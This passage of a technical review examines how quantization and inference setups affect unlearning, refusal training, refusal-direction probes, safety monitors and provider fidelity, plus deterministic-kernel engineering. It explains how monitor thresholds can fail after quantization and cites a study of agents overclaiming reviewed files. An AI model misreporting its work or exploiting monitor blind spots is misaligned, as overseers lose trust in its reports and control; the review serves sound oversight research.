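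| Gradient ascent with continued training | 0.3 → 7.4 | 25.3 → 47.3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 29.0 |
| RMU | 27.2 → 21.8 | 47.8 → 36.8 | 11.1 → 8.4 | 22.4 → 11.2 |
| MASC | 1.1 → 5.8 | 19.4 → 28.8 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 30.9 → 25.5 |

After quantization, MASC kept almost all of its forgetting on the novels and most of it on the news articles. It also did a lot of damage on the news articles, where the score on retained text fell from 54.9 to 23.1 at full precision, compared with a drop from 69.1 to 65.3 on the novels.

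RMU's scores fell at 4 bits, although its designers did not build it to withstand quantization. RMU and KUDA both change how the model represents a topic, instead of directly making particular tokens less likely. That may be why they withstand quantization better, but two methods are too few to be sure.

Knowledge that stays hidden after quantization may still be in the model. When Fang and colleagues prompted an RMU model to focus on key words in each question, its accuracy rose above that of a model retrained without the text targeted for removal. The accuracy of a KUDA model stayed below that level.

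Developers can therefore reduce the problem by choosing a method that still worked after 4-bit rounding in tests, but they have not solved it. The successful tests used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and some of those models lost a lot of other knowledge. Results also depend on training details. Gradient ascent with continued training left a copying score of 17.9 on the novels after 4-bit rounding in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but 0 in Di Gennaro and colleagues'.

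### Could rounding erase safety training too?

The arithmetic applies to any training that moves weights by much less than a quantization step, which could include refusal training or a late patch for one dangerous behaviour. If rounding erased such training, a 4-bit build would behave like a 4-bit build of the model before that training.

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) has data for this comparison. It tested Qwen3-4B and two altered copies on 313 dangerous requests. One copy's weights had been edited to remove the refusal direction. The other, SafeRL, had extra reinforcement learning that rewarded both safety and helpfulness, and it tends to offer a safe alternative instead of a flat refusal.

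Qwen3-4B gave a standard refusal to 70.6% of the requests at 16 bits and 72.8% at 4 bits. Both altered copies gave none at either precision. If rounding had erased the edit or the extra training, standard refusals should have returned. The share of replies that an AI judge rated harmful also stayed far from Qwen3-4B's 4.8%, at 32.9% for SafeRL and 87.5% for the edited copy. (SafeRL's rate is high partly because the judge tends to penalize long, helpful-sounding answers.)

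The audits of quantized models are also evidence that quantization doesn't generally erase the effects of fine-tuning, since that would make 4-bit builds refuse less. Most of Prasad and Pal's AWQ builds were at least as safe as the originals, and Kaya's 4-bit Llama refused more often. Refusal training may usually change the weights more than unlearning does, or in ways that rounding disturbs less.

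Erasure could still explain why some builds lost refusals. The audits compared each 4-bit build with its 16-bit original, but not with a 4-bit build of the model before safety training, so erasure can't be ruled out. The safety training most like unlearning is a brief patch with a low learning rate just before release, and it is probably the most vulnerable to erasure. A developer can protect such a patch from rounding by storing it as a small 16-bit adapter alongside the 4-bit weights.

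### Does the refusal direction move?

Some safety tools work on a model's internal state instead of its replies. A probe is a small classifier that checks that state for signs of, say, a harmful request. A steering direction is a list of numbers that developers add to the state to change the model's behaviour. If developers fit these tools to a 16-bit model but serve a quantized version, the tools may no longer match the model's internal state.

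In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) re-identified the refusal direction in compressed versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After quantization with LLM.int8() or AWQ, the best direction stayed at the same layer and token position, but pruning usually moved it. In the compressed Llama 2 models, removing the re-identified direction made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

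Both quantization methods halved the model's size, so the AWQ builds were at 8 bits, not the more common 4. Chhabra and Khalili also fitted a new direction to each compressed model, so they did not test whether a direction fitted at 16 bits would still work after compression.

They reported a cosine similarity of 0.996 between the original and quantized directions. This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that such a number means little without knowing how closely two estimates of the same direction would agree. If researchers split their prompts into two halves and estimate the direction from each, the expected similarity is about

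1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = n × ρ² / d.

Here n is the number of prompts of each kind and d is the number of dimensions in the internal state. The separation ρ is the distance between the average harmful and harmless states, divided by the typical spread of a single dimension. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, n was 89, ρ was 61.3 and d was 1,536, which gives an expected similarity of 0.982.

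Varshney argues that readers cannot interpret the 0.996 because the number of prompts behind it is unreported. However, Chhabra and Khalili describe using 128 training prompts of each kind to find the direction. If the 0.996 comes from those prompts, the formula gives a baseline of 0.967 to 0.987, depending on how the separation carries over to a larger model. The 0.996 is above that range, so the direction probably moved very little at 8 bits.

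In Varshney's own test, the direction did move at 4 bits, rotating about 15 degrees from the 16-bit direction (a similarity of 0.9647, compared with 0.9999 at 8 bits). Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the whole rotation, because two estimates from separate halves of the prompts in the 4-bit model had a similarity of 0.9803 (11 degrees), with a typical variation of 0.0052. The test covers one small model with simulated quantization.

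### Do monitors still work?

A 15-degree rotation doesn't necessarily disable a monitor. In the same test, readings along the refusal direction were still about 93% as large at 4 bits as at 16. But a monitor raises an alarm when a reading passes a threshold, and researchers often test monitors with AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one.

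Suppose three harmful prompts have readings of 6, 7 and 8, three harmless ones have 1, 2 and 3, and the monitor flags anything above 5. If quantization lowers every reading by 3, the harmful prompts still rank highest, so AUROC is still perfect, but the monitor flags nothing. In a simulation of this kind of shift, Varshney found that accuracy fell from 73.5% to 55.0% with no change in AUROC.

The largest study compared probes before and after quantization in 840 cases and found median AUROC changes of only −0.002 to −0.006 (Duan, 2026, as reported by Varshney). The probes therefore still ranked prompts well, but AUROC doesn't test thresholds, so the old ones may not have worked. Fine-tuning the model did far more damage than quantization.

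Prosvirnin and colleagues used a different readout, which estimates, just before a model begins its reply, the words it is disposed to use. They counted words related to danger or refusal and scored how well the count distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones with alarming wording. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Harmful replies, 16-bit → 4-bit |
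|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.975 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.973 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, SafeRL | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.979 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.854 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal removed | 0.593 | 0.604 | 0.679 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

Quantizing to 8 bits changed little. At 4 bits, the smallest model became worse at recognizing danger, and the model with refusal removed closed almost a quarter of its gap to Qwen3-4B. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding erased part of the edit that removed refusal. This is some evidence that quantization can erase a small weight change, although the model still gave no standard refusals.

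Prosvirnin and colleagues also found that words suggesting compliance became more closely associated with dangerous requests in the three ordinary Qwen models at 4 bits. They call increased compliance the main vulnerability of quantized models, but their behavioural results do not support this, since the share of harmful replies did not rise in any of the six models at 4 bits. They refitted the readout for every model and precision, so they did not test whether a readout fitted at 16 bits would work at 4 bits.

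Kaya applied a 16-bit refusal direction to 4-bit builds, and the readings predicted behaviour poorly. In Llama, the readings rose by a similar amount in the free-start and forced-start tests, but behaviour shifted only in the free-start test.

Compressing the key-value cache can also disturb a model's internal state, even if the weights haven't changed since the monitor was fitted. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the error from a 3-bit cache fell along the refusal direction at each model's most sensitive layer. The amount was 7.50 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.91 in Mistral 7B, mainly because the total error was 4.5 times as large in the Qwen model. A monitor tested with a 16-bit cache therefore needs retesting if the service compresses the cache.

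Evidence on steering is even scarcer. Varshney has collected 45,000 replies to test whether a steering tool made at 16 bits works on a quantized model, but is withholding the results until people have checked the program that detects refusals.

Developers can test a monitor by running the same labelled prompts through the 16-bit model and the deployed build, then plotting the two sets of readings against each other. If all the readings have shifted by a similar amount, a new threshold should fix most of the problem. In Varshney's simulations, a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy after a large shift. It recovered only 17% to 37% when the signal had weakened relative to the noise, and in that case the developer would probably need to refit the monitor on the quantized model.

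## Reports from live services and what developers disclose

Developers can retest a monitor or a refusal rate on the deployed build because they control it. People who use a model through a commercial service usually can't see its number format, chip or inference engine. Most of what they know about these comes from companies' incident reports, testers who compare services, and what developers choose to disclose.

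### How a TPU bug dropped Claude's most probable token

In September 2025 Anthropic published a postmortem on several weeks when some Claude models gave worse answers. The company runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all three, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*. One of the three bugs occurred only on TPUs, in the code that picks each token from the model's probabilities.

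Anthropic's postmortem traces the fault to a precision mismatch. Claude computed its next-token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in FP32. To save time, Google's XLA compiler converted some operations to FP32 and left others in BF16. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable could then produce different results, and that token was sometimes excluded from the candidates.

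Suppose, for example, that the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.4305 and 0.4301. In FP32 the first is ahead, but in BF16 both round to 0.4297, and code that breaks ties by position may choose the second. If one operation uses FP32 and another uses BF16, they can disagree about which token leads, and the software can discard the more likely one.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch that caused this, and removed the workaround because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had been hiding a second problem, a compiler bug in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the search sometimes returned completely wrong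 results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after the search, and on whether debugging tools were on.

The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic believed it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. The company withdrew the new code, then replaced the approximate search with an exact one and moved more of the sampling arithmetic to FP32, which slightly reduced speed.

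Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so its final answer may still be right. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen failures. Two unrelated faults in the same weeks made the reports harder to interpret. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The other, a configuration error on TPU servers, corrupted the output of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Neither was a precision problem, although users would have noticed similar symptoms.

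Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places and better tools for investigating users' reports. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. A unit test might have caught the faulty search, but it could also have missed the bug, which depended on the surrounding operations.

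The two faults have different consequences for safety. Operations at different precisions should produce different top tokens only when two tokens are nearly tied, so the margin rule still gives some protection. The faulty search could drop the top token however large its lead. If a model gave the first word of a refusal a probability of 99% and the search dropped it, the reply would have to start with a different word. Anthropic's account covers the quality of answers and gives no refusal rates, so it is unknown whether any refusals were lost.

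### One open-weight model, many providers

Anyone with suitable hardware can serve an open-weight model, and popular models have many providers. In October 2026, *Qwen3.8 27B API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 20 providers of that model. The cheapest served it in FP4, several others used FP8, and at least one had no stated format.

OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests on to such providers, tested the same model at 16, 8 and 4 bits in November 2026 and found no difference in task success. OpenRouter has an interest in that result because it sells access to the providers, but the software company Quesma found much the same with downloadable builds. A 4-bit build matched the BF16 original on a coding benchmark, while a 1-bit build failed badly. Neither comparison measured refusals, and Kadadekar's audit found builds that refused far fewer requests, with little loss in quality scores.

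The same model can score very differently across providers, even when its released weights are already at 4 bits. In August 2025 Willison discussed a chart from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which had run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 32 times on the AIME 2025 maths problems at each of eleven providers. Six had a median score of 93.3%. The other five scored 90.0%, 86.7%, 83.3%, 80.0% and 36.7%. On this 30-problem test, 90.0% is one problem fewer than 93.3%, but 36.7% is 17 fewer. Reordered sums are very unlikely to cause a gap that large.

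Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, investigated similar complaints about its own open-weight models. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company attributes a significant portion of them to wrong decoding settings, such as the temperature. It now enforces the right settings on its own service. Its engineers later compared several providers with that service and found widespread differences. According to the blogger smitchaudhary, some providers' results in earlier rounds of Moonshot's tests were only about 50% similar to the official service's.

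Prompt templates caused some of the problems. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes using Moonshot's test to find out why Kimi K2 often failed to call software tools correctly on vLLM. The engineer mainly advises users to download a version of the model with a corrected chat template. As in Pape and colleagues' laboratory comparison of engines, the fix did not involve the number format.

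Moonshot has published its test suite so that others can check a provider. The suite first confirms that the service applies the required settings, then runs five benchmarks covering reading text in images, other visual questions, maths, tool calls and programming. The maths test requires very long replies because faults in the key-value cache and damage from quantization may not show up in short ones. The full suite contains no safety test and takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

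In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing an index that compares providers' accuracy with that of its own deployment of the official weights. A score of 100% means that the provider matches that deployment. The index started with GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It too measures capabilities, not refusals.

### Safety results that depended on the provider

Some developers hope to catch dangerous plans by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A paper by Arun Jose, who posts online as Jozdien, appeared to show that this reasoning is often illegible, with DeepSeek's R1 model as a prominent example. nostalgebraist's *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026) reran the R1 experiment with the same code but a different provider. Each run collected three replies to each of 100 difficult science questions. An AI judge then scored the reasoning, giving higher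 scores to less legible text.

| Provider | Average illegibility score | Replies scoring 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original experiment) | 4.3 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (repeat) | 2.3 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The gibberish disappeared, and the model gave fewer wrong answers. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. DeepSeek no longer serves R1 itself, so there was no official service to compare them with. But a faulty setup is more likely to lower accuracy than raise it, which suggests Targon's was the faulty one.

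Both providers apparently served R1 in FP8, so the number format alone cannot explain the difference. Nobody has identified the cause. Jose accepted that bad inference setups had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He added that he should have first run capability tests on several providers to find one that served the model properly.

In this case, the setup made a model look less safe than it was. The same kind of fault could also hide a problem by making a model too incoherent to carry out a harmful plan during testing.

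*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measured whether agents claim to have reviewed more files than they have. In 50 runs with each of two providers, a DeepSeek model missed 61% of the planted details when Baidu served it and 42% when Novita did. If each run counted as one hit or miss, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points, so the 19-point gap could be chance, though a real difference is more likely. The researchers pooled the two providers and state that the combined figure describes a particular mixture of services, not the model alone.

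### Testing whether a service runs the stated model

A provider that charges for a full-precision model can save money by serving a smaller or quantized one instead. The researchers Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a statistical test for this, called model equality testing. An auditor collects many replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which pairs of replies match. The test statistic, a form of maximum mean discrepancy, is

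(average match within the trusted replies) + (average match within the service's replies) − 2 × (average match between the two).

Suppose every reply is one word, and the trusted model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the service gives each answer half the time. Two trusted replies match with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Two service replies match with a probability of 0.5, and so do a trusted reply and a service reply. The statistic is 0.52 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.02. It would be zero if the trusted model and the service had the same probabilities. To check whether a value is larger than chance would produce, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two groups and recalculates the statistic.

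In 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services as differing from the weights Meta had released, as collectgarbage reports in *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer*. This is the closest available figure to a failure rate for live services, but it counts every detectable difference, including harmless ones, and does not identify the cause. Incident reports are even less useful for estimating a rate, because they include only faults that a company noticed and chose to publish.

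The blog's own audit tried to separate quantization from other causes by comparing FP4 services for two models with the developers' own FP8 services. Third parties had quantized GLM 5.2 to FP4 after training, while DeepSeek had trained V4 Flash to run in FP4. Both FP4 services for GLM 5.2 had a detectably different distribution of replies from the developer's service, but neither FP4 service for V4 Flash did. One company, DeepInfra, served both models in FP4 and differed detectably from the developer only on GLM 5.2, so quantization after training is a more likely explanation than DeepInfra's software in general.

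The evidence for practical harm was weaker. The two GLM services solved maths problems in 82 and 85 of 90 attempts, compared with 88 for the developer's service, a difference that could be due to chance. The blog's main outcome, chosen in advance, was the number of runaway replies, which use up the token limit without giving an answer. The FP4 services for GLM produced five and the FP8 service produced none, too few for a significant result. The audit also used only problems that the developer's service had already solved once, which slightly favours that service.

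Benchmarks can miss problems that users notice. The blog reports that NVIDIA's own FP4 version of GLM-5.2 lost at most 0.81 points on any of five benchmarks and gained on three. But the provider Umans withdrew an FP4 version shortly after a four-day trial. Users had complained that its reasoning broke down even before the context became long. Umans now serves models only at the precision used in the last stage of their training.

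*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs fewer queries. The auditor generates several replies with a trusted copy of the model, scores them together with the service's reply, and records the rank of the service's reply. Every rank is equally likely if the service uses the same model, but some ranks become more common if it uses a different one. The researchers tried this on a service that answers only some requests with a 4-bit version of Gemma 2 9B.

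Tests need to detect mixtures because a dishonest provider might quantize only some replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider could recognize benchmark questions and send only those to the full model. All these tests need a trusted copy of the weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude.

### What developers and researchers disclose

Users of closed models often don't know which version they are using or what number format it runs in. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots with the models offered through their APIs. The researchers had to match chatbots to API models by name and public documentation, because companies generally don't reveal which exact model produces each reply. Developers can also change a served model without consulting its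 users, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*.

Developers of open-weight models tend to disclose more about numerical precision, but they may not report safety tests for each version. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model released in BF16, with an FP8 version planned. Its developers advise anyone deploying it to run safety tests first, and to log the quantization, template and decoding settings to help investigate incidents.

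The company RadixArk describes its 4-bit build of Qwen3.8-27B in unusual detail, enough for a user to reproduce it. It names the chip, the quantization tool and the layers in each format. It calibrated the build on 1,024 samples of news text, which would contain few if any refusals. The only evaluations it lists are the GSM8K maths test and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, so users can't tell from these results whether the build refuses as often as the original model.

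Releasing a model at 4 bits removes one difference between the model that is tested and the model that people use. The blogger dangkai4u describes this as a growing practice, citing gpt-oss, which stores most of its weights in MXFP4, and DeepSeek-V4, which stores its experts in FP4. OpenAI says in the gpt-oss documentation that it ran all its evaluations with the same MXFP4 weights, so the results apply to the weights that people download. But they do not cover every provider's engine and settings, as the spread of AIME scores for gpt-oss-120b across providers showed.

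Researchers who test models often leave out the same details. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of 28 models on Australian clinical policy, recorded which provider answered each request but not the quantization that providers used for open-weight models, some of which had more than one provider across runs. Publishing code does not always help. Verma notes that a third of the code repositories in Pape and colleagues' survey did not list their software dependencies.

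Several groups have proposed reporting standards. Masoudian and colleagues ask for the inference engine, its version and all generation settings. In *Randomness in large language models* (July 2026), Coqueret, Llull and colleagues proposed a standard for economics articles and the data and code published with them. They used language models to classify the tone of company filings and showed how variation in the labels carried over into later statistical results. They advise treating a model's output as one draw from a distribution instead of a fixed measurement.

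*Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) has the most relevant checklist for quantized models. It asks for the following:

- the exact model version, used for both speed and accuracy tests
- the engine, its version and any changed settings
- the type and number of GPUs
- the input and output lengths, and the batch size or request rate
- a BF16 baseline timed on the same setup
- the test software, prompt template, sample size and standard errors
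- the calibration data, with confirmation that it does not overlap with the test data

None of the sources in that review met all seven requirements, and none reported standard errors. The checklist covers speed and accuracy, so a safety version would also need refusal rates for the baseline and the quantized build on the same prompts.

These standards are voluntary, and European rules do not always require quantized versions to be tested. Developers of the most capable models who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to updating their safety reports if a model's capabilities or tendencies change materially. Without testing the quantized version, it is hard to know whether quantization has caused such a change. Under European Commission guidelines from the same month, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's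 duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Quantizing a finished model takes far less than that, so a provider that converts a model to 4 bits would normally stay below the threshold, even if the model then refused fewer harmful requests.

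## Engineering demonstrations of exact reproducibility and what they cost

Even when a tester records every detail of a setup, running it again can give a different reply. Since 2025, engineers have built inference software that returns exactly the same bits every time, and researchers have made some calculations match across different types of GPU. These methods make models slower to run, and each removes only some sources of variation.

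### How batch-invariant kernels work

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a request in the same order no matter how many other requests the server is handling. Three operations in a language model contain long sums, and each needs a different fix.

Normalization keeps the numbers in a token's internal state at a standard size. The usual method, RMSNorm, divides each of the n numbers by

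√((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n).

A GPU can give each token in a large batch to a separate core. When a batch has only a few tokens, an ordinary kernel may split a token's sum across several cores to keep them all busy, which regroups the additions. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* explains that Thinking Machines' kernels always use one core for a token's whole sum.

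In the matrix multiplication kernel, each core computes one block of the output and adds up every dot product in that block by itself, even when splitting the dot products would create more parallel work. In tests by Gond and colleagues, the kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's library. Part of the gap is because the kernel doesn't use some newer hardware features, so better engineering could narrow it.

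Attention sums over all the earlier tokens, which would take a single core too long in a long conversation. LMSYS therefore lets SGLang's attention kernels split the sum into pieces of a fixed size. For a conversation with 1,000 stored tokens, an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 tokens on a quiet server and two of 500 on a busy one. With a fixed size of 256, the pieces are always 256, 256, 256 and 232 tokens.

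### How much slower they are

Thinking Machines measured the slowdown in 2025. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, one task took 26 seconds on ordinary vLLM and 42 seconds with the deterministic kernels, 61.5% longer. LMSYS soon reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second, so the same work takes 32% to 56% longer.

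Every request on the server slows down, even if only one needs a repeatable reply. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a server handling eleven ordinary requests generated 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required determinism, the rate fell to 415.

vLLM's current documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as beta. It warns of a possible slowdown but gives no figure. The feature runs on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips, and the list of tested models includes DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

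Turning on batch invariance has not always made outputs reproducible. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's first version of the feature on several small models, and none was batch-invariant on their machines. A developer's post, *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a vLLM test that failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPU with batch invariance turned on. The test compares processing one token at a time with processing four at once. Rane, however, found no changed tokens with batch-invariant kernels across seven serving features. A tester can check a particular server by comparing its outputs for the same prompts under light and heavy load.

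### Generating quickly and checking afterwards

LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues, avoids most of the slowdown by generating a reply with ordinary fast kernels and then checking it. Most kernels add numbers in the same order whenever their input has the same shape, so LLM-42 always checks a fixed number of tokens, adding dummy tokens if there are too few. The check therefore gives the same result on every run.

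Suppose the fast kernels have produced three new tokens and the check produces a different second token. LLM-42 keeps the first token, replaces the second with the check's token, discards the third and continues from there. It also replaces the stored keys and values with those from the check, because small differences in them could change later tokens. Every check yields at least one final token, so the reply always advances.

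When one request in eleven required determinism, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, 2% fewer than the ordinary server. When every request required it, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. It regenerated at most 11% of the tokens.

LLM-42 discards every token after a mismatch, so checking more tokens at a time means regenerating more of them. In a test with live traffic, it regenerated 6.8% of tokens when checking 32 at a time and 46.4% when checking 256 at a time. Very short checks use the GPU inefficiently, so LLM-42 checks short stretches of several replies together.

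LLM-42 cannot yet reuse a prefix cache between the turns of a conversation, which makes it less suitable for testing agents. Letting each user choose determinism also creates a difference between testing and deployment. If testers turn it on and the public does not, the tested replies follow the checking pass while the public's come directly from the fast kernels, so the replies can differ where two tokens are almost equally likely.

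### Different numbers of GPUs

When several GPUs share a layer, each GPU computes part of the same sum in some of the layer's matrix multiplications. One GPU might add eight numbers from left to right, while two GPUs would each add four and then combine the totals. Batch-invariant kernels do not prevent this regrouping.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* solves the problem by always adding in pairs:

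((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + ((5 + 6) + (7 + 8)).

Two GPUs can each compute one half of this expression, or four can each compute one of the inner pairs, without changing the grouping.

The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on competition maths problems in twelve setups, combining 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs with three batch sizes. Ordinary kernels gave twelve different replies to each problem, batch-invariant kernels gave 7.87 on average, and the paired sums gave one. Batch-invariant kernels removed the effect of batch size only on one or two GPUs. On four or eight, each batch size could still give its own reply, so the maximum was 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 replies. Two partial totals have the same sum in either order, but with four or more the order can change the result. Gond and colleagues note that the common "ring" method of combining totals uses an order that depends on a token's position in the batch.

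On four GPUs, the full method took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary BF16 inference. It fixes the order in which GPUs combine their results, but it doesn't control the rounding inside their matrix units, which differs between GPU generations.

### Different GPU generations and makers

Cooper and colleagues' system, ReproFuse, computes the linear layers on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, which follow IEEE 754, instead of its matrix units. It reads BF16 weights, expands them to FP32 inside the kernel and adds the products in an order that depends only on the size of the matrices. It still splits long sums when the batch is small, but combines the parts in a fixed order. When the researchers used atomic additions instead, 50 runs gave 50 different results in 15 of 18 tests.

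The linear layers returned identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases. Cooper and colleagues then compared complete replies from three models on four benchmarks. With ordinary BF16, the reply to between 31% and 100% of problems differed on at least one GPU. LayerCast, an earlier method by Yuan and colleagues that computes in FP32 but allows the kernels to differ between GPUs, reduced the share to at most 0.51%. ReproFuse reduced it to zero in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and to a single problem in the twelfth.

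The remaining difference came from the attention kernel on the H100, because ReproFuse does not replace attention. The gap between the top two logits was identical on the A100 and L40S at 98.4% of positions, but in comparisons with the H100 it was identical at only 9.6%. The replies still matched because these differences were almost always too small to change a token.

ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but neither uses the matrix units. Compared with TF32, a less precise mode that does use them, ReproFuse's matrix multiplications typically took 2.4 times as long when generating tokens and 5.6 times as long when reading prompts. The complete runs used one GPU at a time and models with at most 8 billion weights.

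Cooper and colleagues describe getting identical results on chips from different makers as an open problem. Any chip that follows IEEE 754 could in principle give the same results, but the makers' hardware and software both differ.

vLLM's support for three makers means only that each chip can repeat its own results. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, SGLang's deterministic mode chooses different attention kernels for different chips by default, even for different generations of NVIDIA GPU. Two such servers can each repeat their replies perfectly and still disagree with each other.

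### Repeating a training run

To repeat a training run exactly on one type of GPU, developers need to fix the software versions, random seeds and data order, and set the library options that require deterministic kernels. They also need to stop the software from choosing kernels by timing them, and either keep the same number of GPUs or use a method such as the paired sums.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, fixed the software versions, random seeds and library options. Training runs on the same type of GPU then matched, but runs on three different types produced different models. Even on one type, fixing the seed was not always enough. GPT-2 uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, and the PyTorch random-number function used for it gave varying results for long inputs. The researchers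 had to write their own replacement for that function.

To get the same results on different GPUs, they trained in FP64 and rounded each layer's result to FP32. This removes most differences, but two GPUs can still get results on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. The first GPU therefore records which way it rounded, and the second rounds the same way where needed. The table shows the idea with rounding to whole numbers, where the first GPU's rounded result is 2 in every row.

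| First GPU's value | Recorded choice | Second GPU's value | Second GPU without the record | Second GPU with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4999 | down | 2.5001 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.4998 | down | 2.4999 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.0001 | ignore | 1.9999 | 2 | 2 |

In the last row, copying "down" would wrongly turn 1.9999 into 1, so the first GPU records a choice only when its value is far enough from the rounded result.

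With these records, every pair of GPU types produced identical weights, both when training an image classifier from scratch and when fine-tuning GPT-2. The original run took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the repeat run on the second GPU took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Each training step added about 20 megabytes of records for GPT-2 and 96 megabytes for the classifier, though the second GPU needed only about 20 to 25 of the many millions of choices recorded at each step. GPT-2, the larger model, had only 117 million weights.

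For reinforcement learning, *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* made a sampler on four GPUs match the trainer's probabilities exactly. A small Qwen model then reached 73% on school maths questions, compared to 60% with ordinary kernels.

### Recomputation audits

If a calculation can be repeated exactly, a third party can check a company's claims about a model by rerunning part of the calculation and comparing the results. Such a recomputation audit could reveal that a training company added harmful data or stopped training early, or that a service ran a smaller model than the one it sold. An auditor with the weights and full details of the setup could check a single reply, whereas statistical tests of a service need many.

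In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the trainer regularly computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the model's weights and combines these hashes into a tree with a single hash at the top. The auditor repeats the training and builds its own tree. If the top hashes match, so do all the saved weights. Otherwise, the trainer and auditor search down the tree for the first saved point where their hashes differ, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 points. A judge then needs to repeat only the training between that point and the one before it.

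A trainer could instead provide a cryptographic proof of correct training, which does not require a trusted auditor but is much slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 minutes for one training step of a small image classifier, while their own method took 6 seconds.

### Exact emulation or a tolerance

If the auditor uses a different type of GPU, the results may not match even if the calculation was done honestly. The auditor must then reproduce the original chip's arithmetic, use records like those of Srivastava and colleagues, or accept results that are close enough.

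Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, reproduce the arithmetic of NVIDIA's matrix units on an ordinary processor. They worked out the rounding rules by testing the chips, and their program then matched the hardware on all 100,000 random pairs of small matrices. They illustrate the need for this with the sum

65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001.

An L40S returns 0 and another GPU returns 0.002, so no percentage tolerance could make the two answers match. The paper identifies the second GPU as an A100, but under the paper's own rules an A100 rounds like an L40S, and an H100 would return 0.002.

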